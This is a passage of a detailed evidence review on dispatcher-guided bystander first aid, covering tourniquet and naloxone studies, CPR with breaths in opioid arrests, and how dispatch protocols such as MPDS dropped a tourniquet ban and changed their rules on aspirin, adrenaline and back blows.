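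Even when the victim had lost 1,900 mL of blood, the students estimated that about 22 minutes were left. Blood in the videos flowed at 80 to 400 mL a minute, so the victim would reach the 2,500 mL limit in Scott's simulation within 1.5 to 7.5 minutes. The students also rated the same blood loss as less severe in a woman than in a man, and so recommended a tourniquet for her less often at most of the intermediate volumes.

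A dispatcher can ask about the signs Fraizer lists, which are easier to report than the amount of blood: blood that spurts, pools on the ground or will not stop, clothing or bandages soaked with it, or the loss of part of a limb. Schultz considers recognising the need for a tourniquet the most important part of the protocol. Every leg in Scott's simulation needed a tourniquet, so the simulation could not test this step or show how often a dispatcher would have a caller put one on somebody with a minor cut.

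Tests on an artificial leg leave out the pain caused by a tourniquet tight enough to work. In one experiment with healthy volunteers, the researchers abandoned three applications because of pain. Dispatchers following the script tell the caller to keep the strap tight if the patient complains, but a parent may find that very hard to do to a screaming child. Clothing can also make a tourniquet less effective. When military medics tied an improvised tourniquet over each other's uniforms, it stopped the pulse 70% of the time over summer cloth and 30% over winter cloth. Blood makes the strap and rod slippery. Bordonaro and colleagues want future trials to use simulators that bleed realistically and respond to pressure and packing.

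They also suggest that the lack of stress and chaos in simulations may be the greatest obstacle to using them to judge how useful public tourniquets would be. People who volunteer for a tourniquet study may also be more willing than the average bystander to use a tourniquet.

The simulations also ended when the bleeding stopped or the "patient" died, whereas a real tourniquet stays on until someone can treat the wound. A band that cuts off the blood supply will eventually damage nerves and muscle, and narrow materials such as cord are more likely to do so. Schultz writes that serious complications usually take a few hours to develop. That leaves plenty of time to reach a hospital in a city, but much less time to spare for a hiker or farm worker far from one.

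A loose tourniquet can do harm much sooner. It may block the veins, which carry blood out of the limb, while blood still flows in through the artery, so the wound bleeds faster. The 16 volunteers in Scott's study who left some bleeding may have made this mistake. Scott and colleagues counted these cases separately from the deaths, but some real patients treated this way might have been better off with a hand pressed on the wound.

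### Tourniquets on real patients

The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 is the best-known case of civilians using tourniquets, and people have drawn opposite lessons from it. Jeff Bauman, who lost both legs, says the tourniquets two people improvised for him saved his life. The American Red Cross review describes 35 patients with life-threatening limb injuries, 27 of whom received improvised tourniquets before reaching hospital. All 27 survived, which the review calls "seeming efficacy", but so did the eight patients without a tourniquet.

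Medical Xpress' *In-person training proves most effective method to educate laypeople in bleeding control* (2018), a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, states that later research found all 27 tourniquets had been applied incorrectly. None had a windlass, so based on the manikin tests, we would expect most of them to fail. The patients may have survived anyway because experienced trauma centres were close by and took them quickly. Bauman may be right about his own case, but the series is poor evidence that improvised tourniquets work.

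Larger civilian studies do link early tourniquets with survival. In one that the Red Cross cites, the odds of death were 4.5 times as high for patients who first received a tourniquet at the hospital as for those who received one earlier (confidence interval 1.23 to 16.4). In another, the adjusted odds of survival were 5.86 times as high with a tourniquet (1.41 to 24.47). Both intervals are very wide. The first comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because patients whose bleeding stopped under simple pressure on the way would not have needed a tourniquet at the hospital, which leaves the worst cases in the late group.

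Most of this evidence is also of little use for judging how well bystanders apply tourniquets. In a series of 98 tourniquet cases from Boston's ambulance service between 2005 and 2012, the tourniquet controlled the bleeding in 87 of the 95 patients with available data. Ambulance crews applied most of the tourniquets, usually using rubber surgical tubing, and bystanders applied only three. Bordonaro and colleagues acknowledge that the survival figures represent only a potential benefit if laypeople make more mistakes than professionals.

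Direct pressure is the obvious alternative, since it needs no equipment and the caller can start immediately. The Brigham researchers stress that it can and should control most external bleeding, and Scott told Fraizer that the tourniquet script does not replace it in most situations. But the Red Cross reviewers found no trial that tested commercial and improvised tourniquets separately against manual pressure. Bordonaro and colleagues left pressure out of their review, reasoning that there is less to get wrong. That is plausible, although a bystander can also fail by pressing too gently or repeatedly lifting a hand to look at the wound.

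Whether a dispatcher should recommend a tourniquet may depend on how many people are at the scene. If there are two, Schultz advises that one press on the wound while the other finds or makes a tourniquet. A lone caller has to let go of the wound to do this, which took about three minutes in Scott's study. A simulation could measure how much blood would be lost in that time, but an action threshold also requires the survival benefit and the rate of harm, which can only be measured in real patients. Those figures may take years to collect because dispatchers seldom use the tourniquet script, even though it is now available in every country and language in which MPDS is used.

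## Naloxone: usability tests and ambulance records

Bystanders give naloxone thousands of times a year, and ambulance crews often record it, so there is far more evidence from real patients than for tourniquets. But studies of these records do not separate callers who had a dispatcher's help from those who acted alone. No trial appears to have tested whether telephone guidance on naloxone improves patients' outcomes. The case for guidance rests on small simulations and on the drug's low risk. The main danger is that a caller busy with the drug, or waiting for it to work, neglects the patient's breathing.

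### How an overdose stops the heart

Opioids suppress breathing by quietening the brainstem centres that drive it and by making the brainstem less sensitive to the build-up of carbon dioxide that normally prompts a breath, according to the systematic review *Use of naloxone by EMS for opioid-associated out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. The heart usually keeps beating at first, but as oxygen runs low it pumps less blood, slows and finally stops. *Naloxone and Patient Outcomes in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrests in California* describes this decline as taking several minutes, during which rescue breaths or naloxone could still prevent the arrest.

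Naloxone blocks the receptors that opioids act on, so it can restart breathing, but it supplies no oxygen in the meantime. The American Heart Association's *Part 10*, the special circumstances chapter of its 2025 guidelines, warns that naloxone may take several minutes and repeated doses to work, particularly as a nasal spray or an injection into muscle. Naloxone does not usually reverse the effects of other sedatives, which many overdose patients have also taken. If the heart has stopped and nobody is giving CPR, naloxone is extremely unlikely to help. Rescue breaths supply oxygen straight away and may be enough to keep the heart from stopping.

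### What rescuers should do first

For a suspected overdose, the American Heart Association advises trained rescuers who are sure the person has a pulse to give breaths and naloxone. Lay rescuers do not check for a pulse, so it advises them to give CPR with breaths if the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally. It also advises against delaying CPR or the emergency call to give naloxone or see whether it works. This last recommendation is strong, although it rests on expert opinion.

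ILCOR (2026) gives similar but weaker advice, suggesting that rescuers start CPR without delay and also use naloxone if they suspect opioids. ILCOR's *Opioid specific advanced life support therapies for cardiac arrest* adds that naloxone is warranted when professional crews are unsure whether the patient's heart has stopped.

The American Heart Association acknowledges that starting CPR before naloxone differs from the drug's prescribing information. A caller who reads the leaflet while listening to a dispatcher may therefore get the steps in two different orders.

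It is also unclear whether an untrained caller should give breaths. *Part 10* recommends them for lay rescuers without mentioning training, whereas the American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025), on basic life support for adults, describes compressions alone as appropriate for rescuers who are untrained or unwilling to give breaths. A footnote to the association's earlier *Opioid-Associated Emergency for Lay Responders Algorithm* told people without training in rescue breaths to give adults compressions only. A dispatcher could teach the breaths during the call, but the CPR trials showed that this takes time and that some callers balk at it.

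Some overdose programmes, by contrast, have played down compressions. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* reports that a working group convened by New York State in 2016 concluded that compressions were not required to reverse an overdose. Prevention Point Pittsburgh, a programme that distributes naloxone, then gave them less emphasis in its training. From 2016 to 2023, people reported giving compressions in 711 of 3,004 overdose responses (23.7%). The groups may disagree partly because they have different patients in mind. Most people who overdose still have a heartbeat, but a lay rescuer can't be sure that a particular patient does.

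### Compressions with and without breaths

The randomised trials that support compression-only CPR provide little evidence about overdoses. The best direct evidence comes from a registry in British Columbia. In *Bystander CPR Technique and Outcomes for Cardiac Arrest*, Grunau, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched cardiac arrests between December 2014 and March 2020 with coroners' and hospital records to identify those caused by opioids. The table shows the estimated chance of leaving hospital with good brain function, adjusted for age, sex, whether anyone saw the collapse, the ambulance's arrival time and several other factors.

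| Bystander's action | Opioid-associated arrests (95% confidence interval) | Other arrests (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressions and breaths | 10.8% (5.1–17.3) | 10.5% (8.0–13.1) |
| Compressions only | 4.4% (2.5–6.6) | 9.4% (8.2–10.6) |
| No CPR | 6.3% (4.3–8.5) | 7.0% (6.1–7.9) |

In the opioid group, patients who received breaths did better, and compressions alone appeared no better than doing nothing. One would expect this if compressions were circulating blood that had already lost its oxygen.

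However, only 82 patients in the opioid group received breaths. About nine of them would have recovered well at the 10.8% rate, compared with about four at the rate for compressions alone, so the result depends on roughly five people. Grunau and colleagues note that bystanders who gave breaths may have been more skilled at CPR. They may also have been more likely to recognise an overdose and give naloxone, which the researchers did not adjust for. For another 295 patients, most of whom had received CPR, the records did not show whether it included breaths.

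The study probably understates the value of breaths in one respect, because it included only patients whose hearts had stopped. It left out anyone whose heart kept beating because a bystander breathed for them in time. Together with the physiology, the results are a good reason to include breaths in an overdose script, but they are too uncertain to show how many more patients would survive.

### Substitutes for a trial

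In ILCOR's *Resuscitation care for suspected opioid-associated emergencies*, Castren, Perkins and colleagues (2020) found no studies of any design comparing bystander naloxone plus CPR with CPR alone. ILCOR's latest update, which covers publications up to 29 September 2025, lists no randomised trials. A trial of telephone guidance would be easier to justify than one that withheld naloxone, because dispatch centres could be randomised to different scripts and every caller could still use the drug.

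Castren and colleagues relied partly on four case series with 66 overdose patients. All 39 who received naloxone recovered, as did 24 of the 27 who did not. If naloxone made no difference, all three patients who did not recover would still fall in the group without it about one time in 16. Castren and colleagues also cite a review of 22 observational studies that judged it likely that naloxone distribution programmes reduce deaths. That supports distributing naloxone, but it doesn't show whether bystanders need someone on the phone to tell them how to use it.

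The closest test of telephone guidance is a simulation by Ornato and colleagues (2020), *Feasibility of bystander-administered naloxone delivered by drone to opioid overdose victims*. A simulated 911 dispatcher used a two-way radio to direct 30 people to a drone outside the building, where they collected a nasal spray. The dispatcher then read them scripted instructions for using it. All 30 gave the drug, on average 122 seconds after first contact with the dispatcher, although five had some difficulty with the spray. The drone was already there, so this time does not include its flight. With only 30 people, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

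There was no unguided group for comparison. Drug Topics' *Study: Nasal Spray Naloxone Easiest to Use for Untrained Individuals* describes the nearest substitute, a trial of 207 people without medical training. The researchers randomly assigned each person a nasal spray, an injection kit or an improvised nasal atomiser, gave no instructions, and had them treat a manikin in a distracting public place. To succeed, they had to give the drug within seven minutes without a critical error. The success rates were 66.7% with the spray, 51.5% with the injection and 2.9% with the atomiser. If the groups were of similar size, the gap between the spray and the injection could be due to chance, but the atomiser was clearly much worse.

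About a third of the people with the spray failed without instructions, while everyone in Ornato's simulation succeeded with a dispatcher. The dispatcher can't be credited with the whole difference, because the settings differed and the two teams may have judged success differently. Coaching may also slow down someone who already knows what to do. Uninstructed people with the spray took a median of 16 seconds, compared with 122 seconds in Ornato's simulation. Much of the 122 seconds must have been spent fetching the drug, but a dispatcher should still let a confident caller go ahead.

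Recorded instructions may work too. *Untrained bystanders can administer drone-delivered naloxone, study shows* (Adams, 2024) describes a simulation in which 17 untrained people took naloxone from a drone and watched a video on its screen while an actor playing a panicked observer shouted at them. They took an average of 62 seconds to give the naloxone. Timing began when the drone arrived, so the result doesn't show that video is faster than a dispatcher. Adams says that brain damage begins about four minutes after breathing stops, so even a drone that arrived in three minutes would leave almost no time to spare.

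### Approval for sale without a prescription

In March 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first naloxone nasal spray for sale without a prescription, so people could buy it without a pharmacist or doctor explaining how to use it. *Adverse Effects After Prehospital Administration of Naloxone by Bystanders* (Du Pont, Fenderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the manufacturer's submission included a human-factors study with 71 participants. Such studies test whether people can use a product from its labelling. A study of that size can reveal common misunderstandings but easily miss rarer ones. If 2% of users made a particular mistake, there would be about a one in four chance that none of the 71 participants would make it.

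The manufacturer also reported 27 cases of serious withdrawal among about 27 million doses. Du Pont and colleagues argue that this rate is far too low to match ordinary clinical experience, and that such reporting systems probably miss most adverse events. They still consider the approval reasonable, because trained staff have used naloxone safely for years and overdoses are so dangerous. But they object that regulators had very little data on what happens when bystanders give it.

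### How often bystanders give it

Ohio State Health & Discovery's *Study: Narcan rescues from bystanders are on the rise* reports that ambulance services across the United States recorded 744,078 patients who received naloxone between June 2020 and June 2022. Only 24,990 of them (3.4%) were given it by a layperson before the crew arrived. The study behind those numbers, *Layperson-Administered Naloxone Trends Reported in Emergency Medical Service Activations, 2020-2022* (Gage, Powell and colleagues, 2024), reports that layperson use rose by 43.5% over the period.

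Newer studies report much higher figures. *Impact of Bystander Naloxone on Emergency Medical Transport Refusal After Opioid Overdose* reports that bystanders gave the first dose in 18% of 15,025 nonfatal overdoses in Connecticut. In RENDOR, a project in five US cities, crews ask about doses given before they arrived, information that ordinary ambulance records do not systematically include. *First Dose Naloxone Characteristics When Given by Bystanders Versus EMS* (Sutphin, Falise and colleagues, 2026) reports that bystanders gave the first dose to 641 of 2,392 RENDOR patients (27%).

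Some of the increase since 2022 is probably real, because naloxone became easier to buy. But RENDOR also covers cities with many overdoses and includes a question that other services may not ask. The national figure of 3.4% is therefore probably an undercount. None of these sources includes overdoses for which nobody called an ambulance.

Falise, Culbreth and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Variation in Pre-EMS Naloxone Administration in the United States*, found that 34.4% of RENDOR patients in Detroit received their first dose of naloxone before the ambulance arrived, compared with 66.0% in San Francisco. These figures include doses from police and firefighters. A dispatcher in San Francisco therefore has more reason than one in Detroit to expect that someone at the scene has naloxone or has already used it.

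### What happened to the patients

The RENDOR crews reported no response to the first dose in 49.8% of patients who got it from a bystander and 30.9% of those who got it from the ambulance crew. Breathing improved in 18.6% of the bystander group and 43.2% of the ambulance group. This gap may partly reflect differences between the patients rather than how well bystanders gave naloxone. Only 39.3% of the bystander group had depressed breathing, compared with 71.8% of the ambulance group, and someone who is already breathing well cannot improve much. If all the improvement was among patients with depressed breathing, about 47% of them improved after a bystander's dose and 60% after a crew's.

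The remaining gap could partly reflect how the drug was given, since bystanders nearly always used the nasal spray, while crews gave more than half of their first doses by injection or drip. Crews also had to rely on what bystanders told them about the patient's response, and a bystander may not have waited long enough to see one. Whatever the reason, enough callers give one spray and see no change that a script needs to cover this situation. It is also another reason to keep supporting the patient's breathing.

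Du Pont and colleagues compared side effects in Camden, New Jersey, between 100 patients who received naloxone only from bystanders, including police officers, and 256 who received it only from ambulance crews. Vomiting or nausea, agitation, a seizure or fluid in the lungs followed in 19% of the bystander group and 16% of the ambulance group. The odds ratio was 1.23, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.32, so naloxone from bystanders could plausibly carry less risk than naloxone from crews, or about twice as much. The researchers calculated that a conclusive study would need 6,188 patients.

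They also excluded anyone who received naloxone from both a bystander and a crew. That removed the patients whose first dose had not worked well enough, so the bystander group's better breathing when the crew arrived is weak evidence that the bystanders' doses worked.

Researchers don't yet know whether naloxone helps once the heart has stopped. UC Davis Health's *Naloxone use during cardiac arrest linked to improved survival* (2026) reports better outcomes when ambulance crews gave it in suspected opioid-associated arrests, and its researchers want a clinical trial. ILCOR's update describes two 2024 studies with conflicting results. In Oregon, patients who received naloxone early had 4.41 times the odds of surviving to discharge (confidence interval 1.78 to 10.97). In the other study, from a single urban ambulance service, 4.6% of patients survived with naloxone and 8.6% without it, a difference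 that could be due to chance. Crews choose whom to treat, and they are more likely to give naloxone to younger patients with signs of drug use. These studies also concern professionals who were already giving CPR, so they don't support bystanders giving naloxone before starting CPR.

### Telling an overdose from a cardiac arrest

A caller can give the same answers to a dispatcher's two questions for an overdose as for a cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association's *Updated CPR guidelines aim to save more lives* lists signs that point to opioids, such as very small pupils, gurgling, and blue or grey lips. Small pupils are probably the most useful of these to ask about, because gurgling and a change of colour also occur in cardiac arrest.

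*Performance of the Medical Priority Dispatch System®* (2024) shows how poorly the standard questions identify cardiac arrest where overdoses are common. The researchers examined about 1.65 million emergency calls in British Columbia, including some 4,900 from overdose prevention services, where staff supervise drug use and can respond to an overdose. They counted a patient as in cardiac arrest if the ambulance crew gave compressions on arrival.

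MPDS recommended CPR instructions in 626 of the calls from overdose services (13%). Only two of those patients were in arrest, and the system missed one other patient who was. Its sensitivity in these calls was 66.7%, close to the 62.4% elsewhere, but three patients are too few for a reliable estimate. Over 99% of the recommendations were for people who were not in arrest, a more reliable result because it is based on all 626. Staff trained to give oxygen, breaths and naloxone risked being told to give chest compressions instead.

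The number of cardiac arrests may be low partly because staff can treat people before their hearts stop. If so, dispatchers have a reason to let them continue. The dispatch computer in British Columbia already recognises the addresses of known overdose services, so a different script for those calls would be practical.

Among all drug poisonings in the province, 10.5% of the patients for whom MPDS recommended CPR were in arrest. That is above the 6% action threshold calculated earlier for compressions, whereas the 0.3% at overdose services is far below it. But that threshold is based on the assumption that compressions help patients in arrest and only occasionally injure the others. If compressions alone do little in an opioid-associated arrest, and delay breaths for patients whose hearts are still beating, the threshold for an overdose should be higher. Adding breaths to the instructions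 would help both groups.

Callers sometimes don't tell the dispatcher about the drugs. In focus groups for *There's No Heroin Around Anymore. It's All Fentanyl*, people who had witnessed overdoses recommended telling the dispatcher that the person was "not breathing" or "unresponsive", without mentioning an overdose, so that an ambulance would come without the police. A dispatcher who hears only that will reasonably follow the cardiac arrest script and may never ask about naloxone.

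### The cost of a wrong guess

Naloxone does little to a patient who has taken no opioids, and *Learning in a crisis moment*, a trial of instructions for bystanders, states that it will not harm them. A dispatcher can therefore suggest a spray that is within reach without being confident that the patient has overdosed. The main concern is whether using it interrupts something more useful the caller is doing.

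Naloxone can cause withdrawal, with vomiting and agitation, in people dependent on opioids. RENDOR crews recorded withdrawal in 6.2% of patients after a bystander's first dose and 7.3% after their own, even though bystanders typically gave 4 mg by nose and crews 2 mg. Withdrawal is unpleasant and can make a patient hard to look after, but it is much less dangerous than not breathing. A patient who wakes up may also want to leave. In Camden, about a third of the patients bystanders treated refused to go to hospital or walked away. The American Heart Association advises medical observation because some opioids last longer than naloxone, and breathing can fail again as the naloxone wears off.

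Some alternatives that bystanders try are less safe. *Overdose reversal through peer intervention* describes interviews with 160 people who had witnessed an overdose, most of them with naloxone available. Nearly all reported at least one appropriate response, but nine said someone had walked the overdosing person around, and four said someone had injected the person with a stimulant. A dispatcher could stop a caller from doing either.

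The most serious wrong guess is to treat a cardiac arrest as an overdose and wait for naloxone to work. Using a spray the caller is already holding may take 15 or 20 seconds, but fetching one took Ornato's volunteers about two minutes. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest is usually estimated to fall by 7–10% for each minute without CPR, so a two-minute delay would reduce it by roughly 14–20%. Castren and colleagues thought this risk was unlikely to be a big problem, because large naloxone programmes had not reported such harm. That is only mildly reassuring, since programme staff would seldom learn that a patient had died of a heart attack while someone looked for the spray.

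If two people are at the scene, one can give CPR while the other fetches the naloxone. A lone caller who can give breaths has little reason to leave the patient, because the breaths do the most urgent part of what naloxone would do. The choice is harder if the caller will give only compressions. Leaving to get naloxone could save a patient whose heart is still beating, but it would interrupt CPR for one whose heart has stopped. No study has measured which choice saves more lives.

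## What dispatch protocols allowed, forbade and reversed

Script writers often have to choose an instruction before anyone has tested it on real patients. Dispatch protocols, and the letters and committee papers behind them, record what these experts decided, sometimes why, and when they changed their minds. For example, MPDS dispatchers once had to tell callers not to use a tourniquet, but now coach callers in applying one.

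Most of the published history of MPDS comes from the IAED's own journal, which is a good source for what dispatchers were required to say on the phone but a weaker one for whether a change to the protocol was wise.

### How the tourniquet ban ended

The MPDS bleeding instructions once began with "Do not use a tourniquet." In IAED Journal's *Seeing Red*, a reader Q&A from before the ban ended, a quality coordinator in Greeley, Colorado, asked whether dispatchers had to read that line every time. It had angered a caller whose patient had a cut eyebrow, and the dispatcher lost time calming the caller down. Brett Patterson, answering for the IAED, confirmed that the line was mandatory, though he would not fault a dispatcher for omitting it when the wound was not on a limb. He preferred to keep the line and add that it applied to any other injuries the caller might find, because callers can act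 unpredictably.

The objection to tourniquets came largely from military experience. Fraizer quotes a British military manual, republished by the US government in 1918, which condemned their routine use as a danger to life and limb. Clawson (2016), in *Stop the Bleed*, attributes their bad reputation to the long delays before wounded soldiers reached a surgeon, during which the limb often died. Early civilian ambulance services adopted the restriction, although their patients usually reached hospital much sooner.

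The ban ended in September 2015. On 8 September, an official on the White House's National Security Council staff asked organisations what they were doing to support the Stop the Bleed campaign. Clawson replied on 22 September that the IAED had changed its bleeding instructions within the past week, in time for the release of MPDS 13.0 on 1 October. It had deleted the line from the script and its training scenarios. Dispatchers were now to tell callers who asked about applying a tourniquet to "do what they think is best". They were still not to advise removing one that a bystander had already applied. By the IAED's count, 3,005 dispatch centres in 44 countries used the system at the time.

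Clawson justified the change by saying that modern armies had used purpose-made tourniquets successfully, the devices had improved, and patients now reached trauma centres faster. He also cited the growing number of bombings and mass attacks on civilians, and bystanders' willingness to follow a dispatcher's advice. Faster transport is the most direct answer to the old objection, since a tourniquet usually takes hours to do serious damage. More frequent attacks make the question more urgent without making a tourniquet safer for a particular patient.

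The timing suggests that the campaign influenced when the IAED acted. Clawson's letter was an application to be one of the White House's "exemplary" partners, a title the IAED later received. The IAED had not yet written or tested a script for applying a tourniquet.

For a while, then, dispatchers neither forbade tourniquets nor explained how to use them. That was understandable as a stopgap, but it probably helped few patients. A caller who asked for advice and heard "do what you think is best" was allowed to try a tourniquet but didn't get the coaching that seems to make success likely.

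Full tourniquet instructions came with version 13.2, after the IAED had tried them with 246 volunteers. Fraizer lists eight protocols from which dispatchers can open the instructions, including those for falls, stabbings, traffic accidents and animal attacks. They apply only to an amputation or severe limb injury with serious, uncontrolled bleeding. There are separate steps for commercial tourniquets with Velcro, those without it, and makeshift tourniquets, but clothes belts are excluded.

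Other organisations set different limits. In *Life-threatening bleed*, the British first-aid charity St John Ambulance accepts improvised tourniquets when ambulance control instructs it, and advises that a belt pulled tight can work. The Los Angeles County EMS Agency's templates, revised in April 2026, mention only commercial tourniquets, and only for limb wounds that direct pressure has not controlled. The agency still forbids tourniquets for snakebites.

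Nobody appears to have measured the harm the ban caused. Schultz remembers several incidents from his younger years in which a tourniquet would have been very helpful, but he gives no figures. An estimate would require knowing how many callers were with patients who were bleeding to death from a limb despite direct pressure, and what share of those callers would have tried a tourniquet if the protocol hadn't forbidden it. Since most people in the simulations failed without coaching, removing the ban earlier might have saved few lives, while writing a full script earlier could have saved more.

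### Back blows for choking

A similar reversal, on back blows for choking, took much longer. In 1986 the American Red Cross and the American Heart Association stopped recommending them for patients too big to lie across a rescuer's lap. According to HMP Global Learning Network, they did so at the urging of Henry Heimlich, who promoted abdominal thrusts and called back blows "death blows". The Red Cross brought back blows back in 2006, in a sequence of five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts. The American Heart Association adopted the same sequence for adults and children in 2025 (*New 2025 Guidelines emphasize interventions for choking, overdose and cardiac emergencies*).

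The Skeptical Cardiologist, a doctor's newsletter, quotes the association's explanation that studies of choking adults linked back blows with clearing the airway more often and causing fewer injuries than abdominal thrusts. University of Calgary's *Preparing for the holidays, a lesson in new choking guidelines* (2025) credits research led by Cody Dunne with helping to change the advice. Comparisons between the methods can mislead because bystanders may choose one partly by how badly someone is choking. Even so, this reversal was supported by data from real patients, whereas the IAED dropped its tourniquet ban without any data from dispatch. By April 2026, Los Angeles County's template for dispatchers also included the five-and-five sequence.

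### Aspirin

Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot and can limit the damage from a heart attack. In 2007 it became the first drug that MPDS dispatchers could advise a caller to give (Darata, 2023, *Aspirin Administration By EMDs*). Each centre's medical director, the doctor responsible for its medical policy, still has to approve the use of aspirin. By 2012 about 60% of MPDS centres had adopted the practice.

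Dispatchers have to screen the patient before advising aspirin. EMS1's *National Academies of Emergency Dispatch Develop New Aspirin Diagnostic and Instruction Tool* lists the original exclusions: patients who were not alert, were under 16, had an allergy or any earlier bad reaction to aspirin, or had internal bleeding. A caller can answer most of these questions without examining the patient, though a patient may not know about a bleeding ulcer.

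The IAED later relaxed the rule on alertness. In *Aspirin Administration And Levels Of Alertness* (Clawson, Patterson and Scott, 2022), a dispatch officer in Trinidad and Tobago asked how a patient who was not alert could take a tablet without inhaling it. Scott replied that the change was for slightly impaired patients who could still follow instructions well enough to chew, and that dispatchers should omit the instruction if they were worried about choking. Clawson suggested asking the patient, "Can you chew this aspirin and then swallow it?"

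Scott justified the change partly by noting that no adverse events had been reported. That is limited evidence because dispatchers rarely learn what happens after the crew takes over, so a patient whose stomach bled the next day would probably not appear in the IAED's records. In IAED Journal's *Aspirin Diagnostic*, Clawson argues more informally that an accidental second dose would do little harm because people take much more for a headache, and adds that he has done so himself since he was ten.

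Evidence of benefit from the telephone instruction is also indirect. Clawson calculated that in its first four years the instruction had saved patients a combined 108 years of waiting for aspirin, but this total adds up many short waits and doesn't show how many people lived longer. *Aspirin administration by emergency medical dispatchers*, a study of the tool in use, found that when eligible patients did not follow the advice, the reason in 44.4% of cases was that they had no aspirin.

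Experts can require more certainty for a treatment than for sending help. MPDS treats pain above the navel in patients of a certain age as a possible heart attack when deciding which crew to send, but dispatchers do not offer aspirin for it. Patterson (2018), in *Until Proven Otherwise?*, explains that the dispatch rule was meant to get the patient a proper assessment, not to encourage treatment beforehand. Upper abdominal pain can also come from a bleeding ulcer, which aspirin could make worse, although he doesn't give that reason. He was willing to reconsider excluding these patients from aspirin if outcome data showed that more of them were having heart attacks than he expected.

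### Adrenaline

MPDS 13.0, the version that dropped the tourniquet ban, also introduced instructions for adrenaline (epinephrine) injectors, which treat life-threatening allergic reactions. Murray (2026), in *A Decade of PAI Protocol P*, reports that since an IAED update in October 2025, dispatchers have advised patients with clear symptoms to take adrenaline even if it was prescribed to someone else, because these reactions can kill without prompt treatment. The update also covers nasal sprays.

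Los Angeles County's template is stricter. It has the caller help with an injector if the patient has a history of severe allergic reactions and a prescription for an injector. This protects people who have mistaken a panic attack or a mild rash for a severe reaction, but excludes anyone having their first one. MPDS relies on the patient's present symptoms instead, so it depends more on the caller's description.

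The MPDS script also includes a reply for callers who ask about expired injectors. It is based on studies that found 90% of the adrenaline remained two to three years after the expiry date and more than 70% after five to seven years. For someone with no other injector, a weakened dose is likely to be much better than none.

The scripts also have to change with the devices they cover. IAED Journal's *MPDS v14.0* (2023) reports that the IAED removed its instructions for one injector, Twinject, and added instructions for two others. It gives no medical objection to Twinject, so the removal should not be read as a warning about the drug.

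### Defibrillators

Fetching a defibrillator can interrupt chest compressions. ILCOR's *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (Bray, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises dispatchers to ask about a defibrillator once CPR has started, and to offer directions for fetching one only if more than one rescuer is present. Both recommendations are good practice statements.

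The order differs slightly in Los Angeles County, where the caller sends someone to look for a defibrillator before starting compressions. If a second person is already there, this should take only a few seconds. Under both protocols, a lone rescuer stays with the patient.

A locked cabinet can cause further delay once the helper reaches the defibrillator. Bray and colleagues advise against locks, which owners install to prevent theft and vandalism. Most studies found that fewer than 2% of devices were stolen, missing or vandalised. In two simulations, extra security significantly slowed retrieval. Half of the 50 first responders in one survey had injured themselves getting at a defibrillator behind breakable glass.

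### What callers are told not to do

Los Angeles County's template contains dozens of prohibitions. The table gives a selection, with any exception and any reason that appears beside it.

| Prohibition | Exception | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Giving food or drink | Sugar for an alert patient with suspected low blood sugar | None |
| Moving an injured patient | Immediate danger | None |
| Sweeping a finger blindly through a choking patient's mouth | Removing an object the rescuer can see | It could push the object deeper |
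| Pulling out an impaled object | None | None |
| Putting ice or a tourniquet on a snakebite, or sucking out the venom | None | None |
| Giving alcohol or caffeine to a patient with hypothermia | None | It may make the hypothermia worse |
| Restraining a patient during a seizure, or putting anything in the mouth | None | None |
| Encouraging a breathless patient to breathe into a paper bag | None | None |

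Leaving out reasons keeps a script short, and a caller in an emergency rarely needs them. But the people who maintain the script need to know the reasons, or they may not notice when one no longer applies. The tourniquet ban, for example, outlasted the long evacuation times that had justified it.

The ban on food and drink is among the most common prohibitions, and also appears in the ACT Government's *Clinical Dispatch Guidelines* (2014), from the Australian Capital Territory. Hospitals usually impose it because the patient might need surgery. First10EM's *Let them eat*, a doctor's blog post, argues that emergency departments apply the ban far too widely, since the vast majority of patients never need an operation. That argument is weaker for a telephone script, because a patient who waits a few minutes for an ambulance loses little by not eating. Los Angeles County's rule for diabetics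 suggests that choking is another concern, since it allows alert patients juice or sweets but forbids giving anything by mouth to those who are not alert.

The rule against moving an injured patient protects a possibly damaged neck, but it also has exceptions for greater dangers. Patterson told a reader of IAED Journal that callers should still control serious bleeding after a road accident. He wrote that the bleeding was a greater risk than aggravating a neck injury that probably did not exist, and that the caller could treat the bleeding without moving the patient much. If a swimmer with a suspected neck injury is not breathing, Los Angeles County's instructions are to steady the neck, take the patient out of the water and start CPR.

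### What nobody has scripted

A script may omit an action because it is dangerous, because it is unnecessary or because the writers never considered it. Los Angeles County's poisoning instructions rule out food and drink and cover what to do if the patient vomits, but they do not mention making the patient vomit. A dispatcher who follows them will not suggest it, but has nothing to read to a caller who is about to try it. The county's chest pain instructions also omit aspirin, which MPDS dispatchers may offer after screening. The template alone does not show whether the county's doctors rejected aspirin or never considered it.

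The IAED has sometimes explained such gaps. When a Dutch medical manager asked about the hazards of electric cars after a crash, Patterson replied that MPDS had no special instructions for them and that he had seen none proposed. IAED Journal's *Help, There's Not a Protocol for This* gives other examples, including acid attacks, multiple births and several overdose arrests at once. Patterson explains there that protocols are based on probabilities, and "not everything is reasonably probable". In these cases he expects experienced dispatchers to improvise with the protocol's aims in mind.

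A dispatcher therefore has some freedom where the script gives no instruction, but must obey a mandatory prohibition. Other instructions are optional. *Consensus Shifts* (Clawson and Patterson, 2012) discusses an instruction to turn a patient who becomes less awake and vomits. It is labelled "Appropriate", which leaves the decision to the dispatcher.

Dispatchers are supposed to question the caller before giving even a suitable instruction. *Stand-Alone PAIs Violate Standard of Care*, in IAED Journal, quotes an American Society for Testing and Materials standard that requires the same person to question the caller and then give the medical instructions. Someone who did not question the caller may not know about an answer that makes the instruction unsafe.

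Gaps in dispatch protocols can take years to fill. Version 14.0 of MPDS, released in April 2023 after more than seven years of work, added steps for rolling a face-down patient onto the back and for giving CPR when the caller cannot turn the patient over. Anyone can propose a change. In IAED Journal's *Alcohol Poisoning*, Scott asks that proposals include documented cases, the protocol used, any known patient outcomes and a suggested solution.

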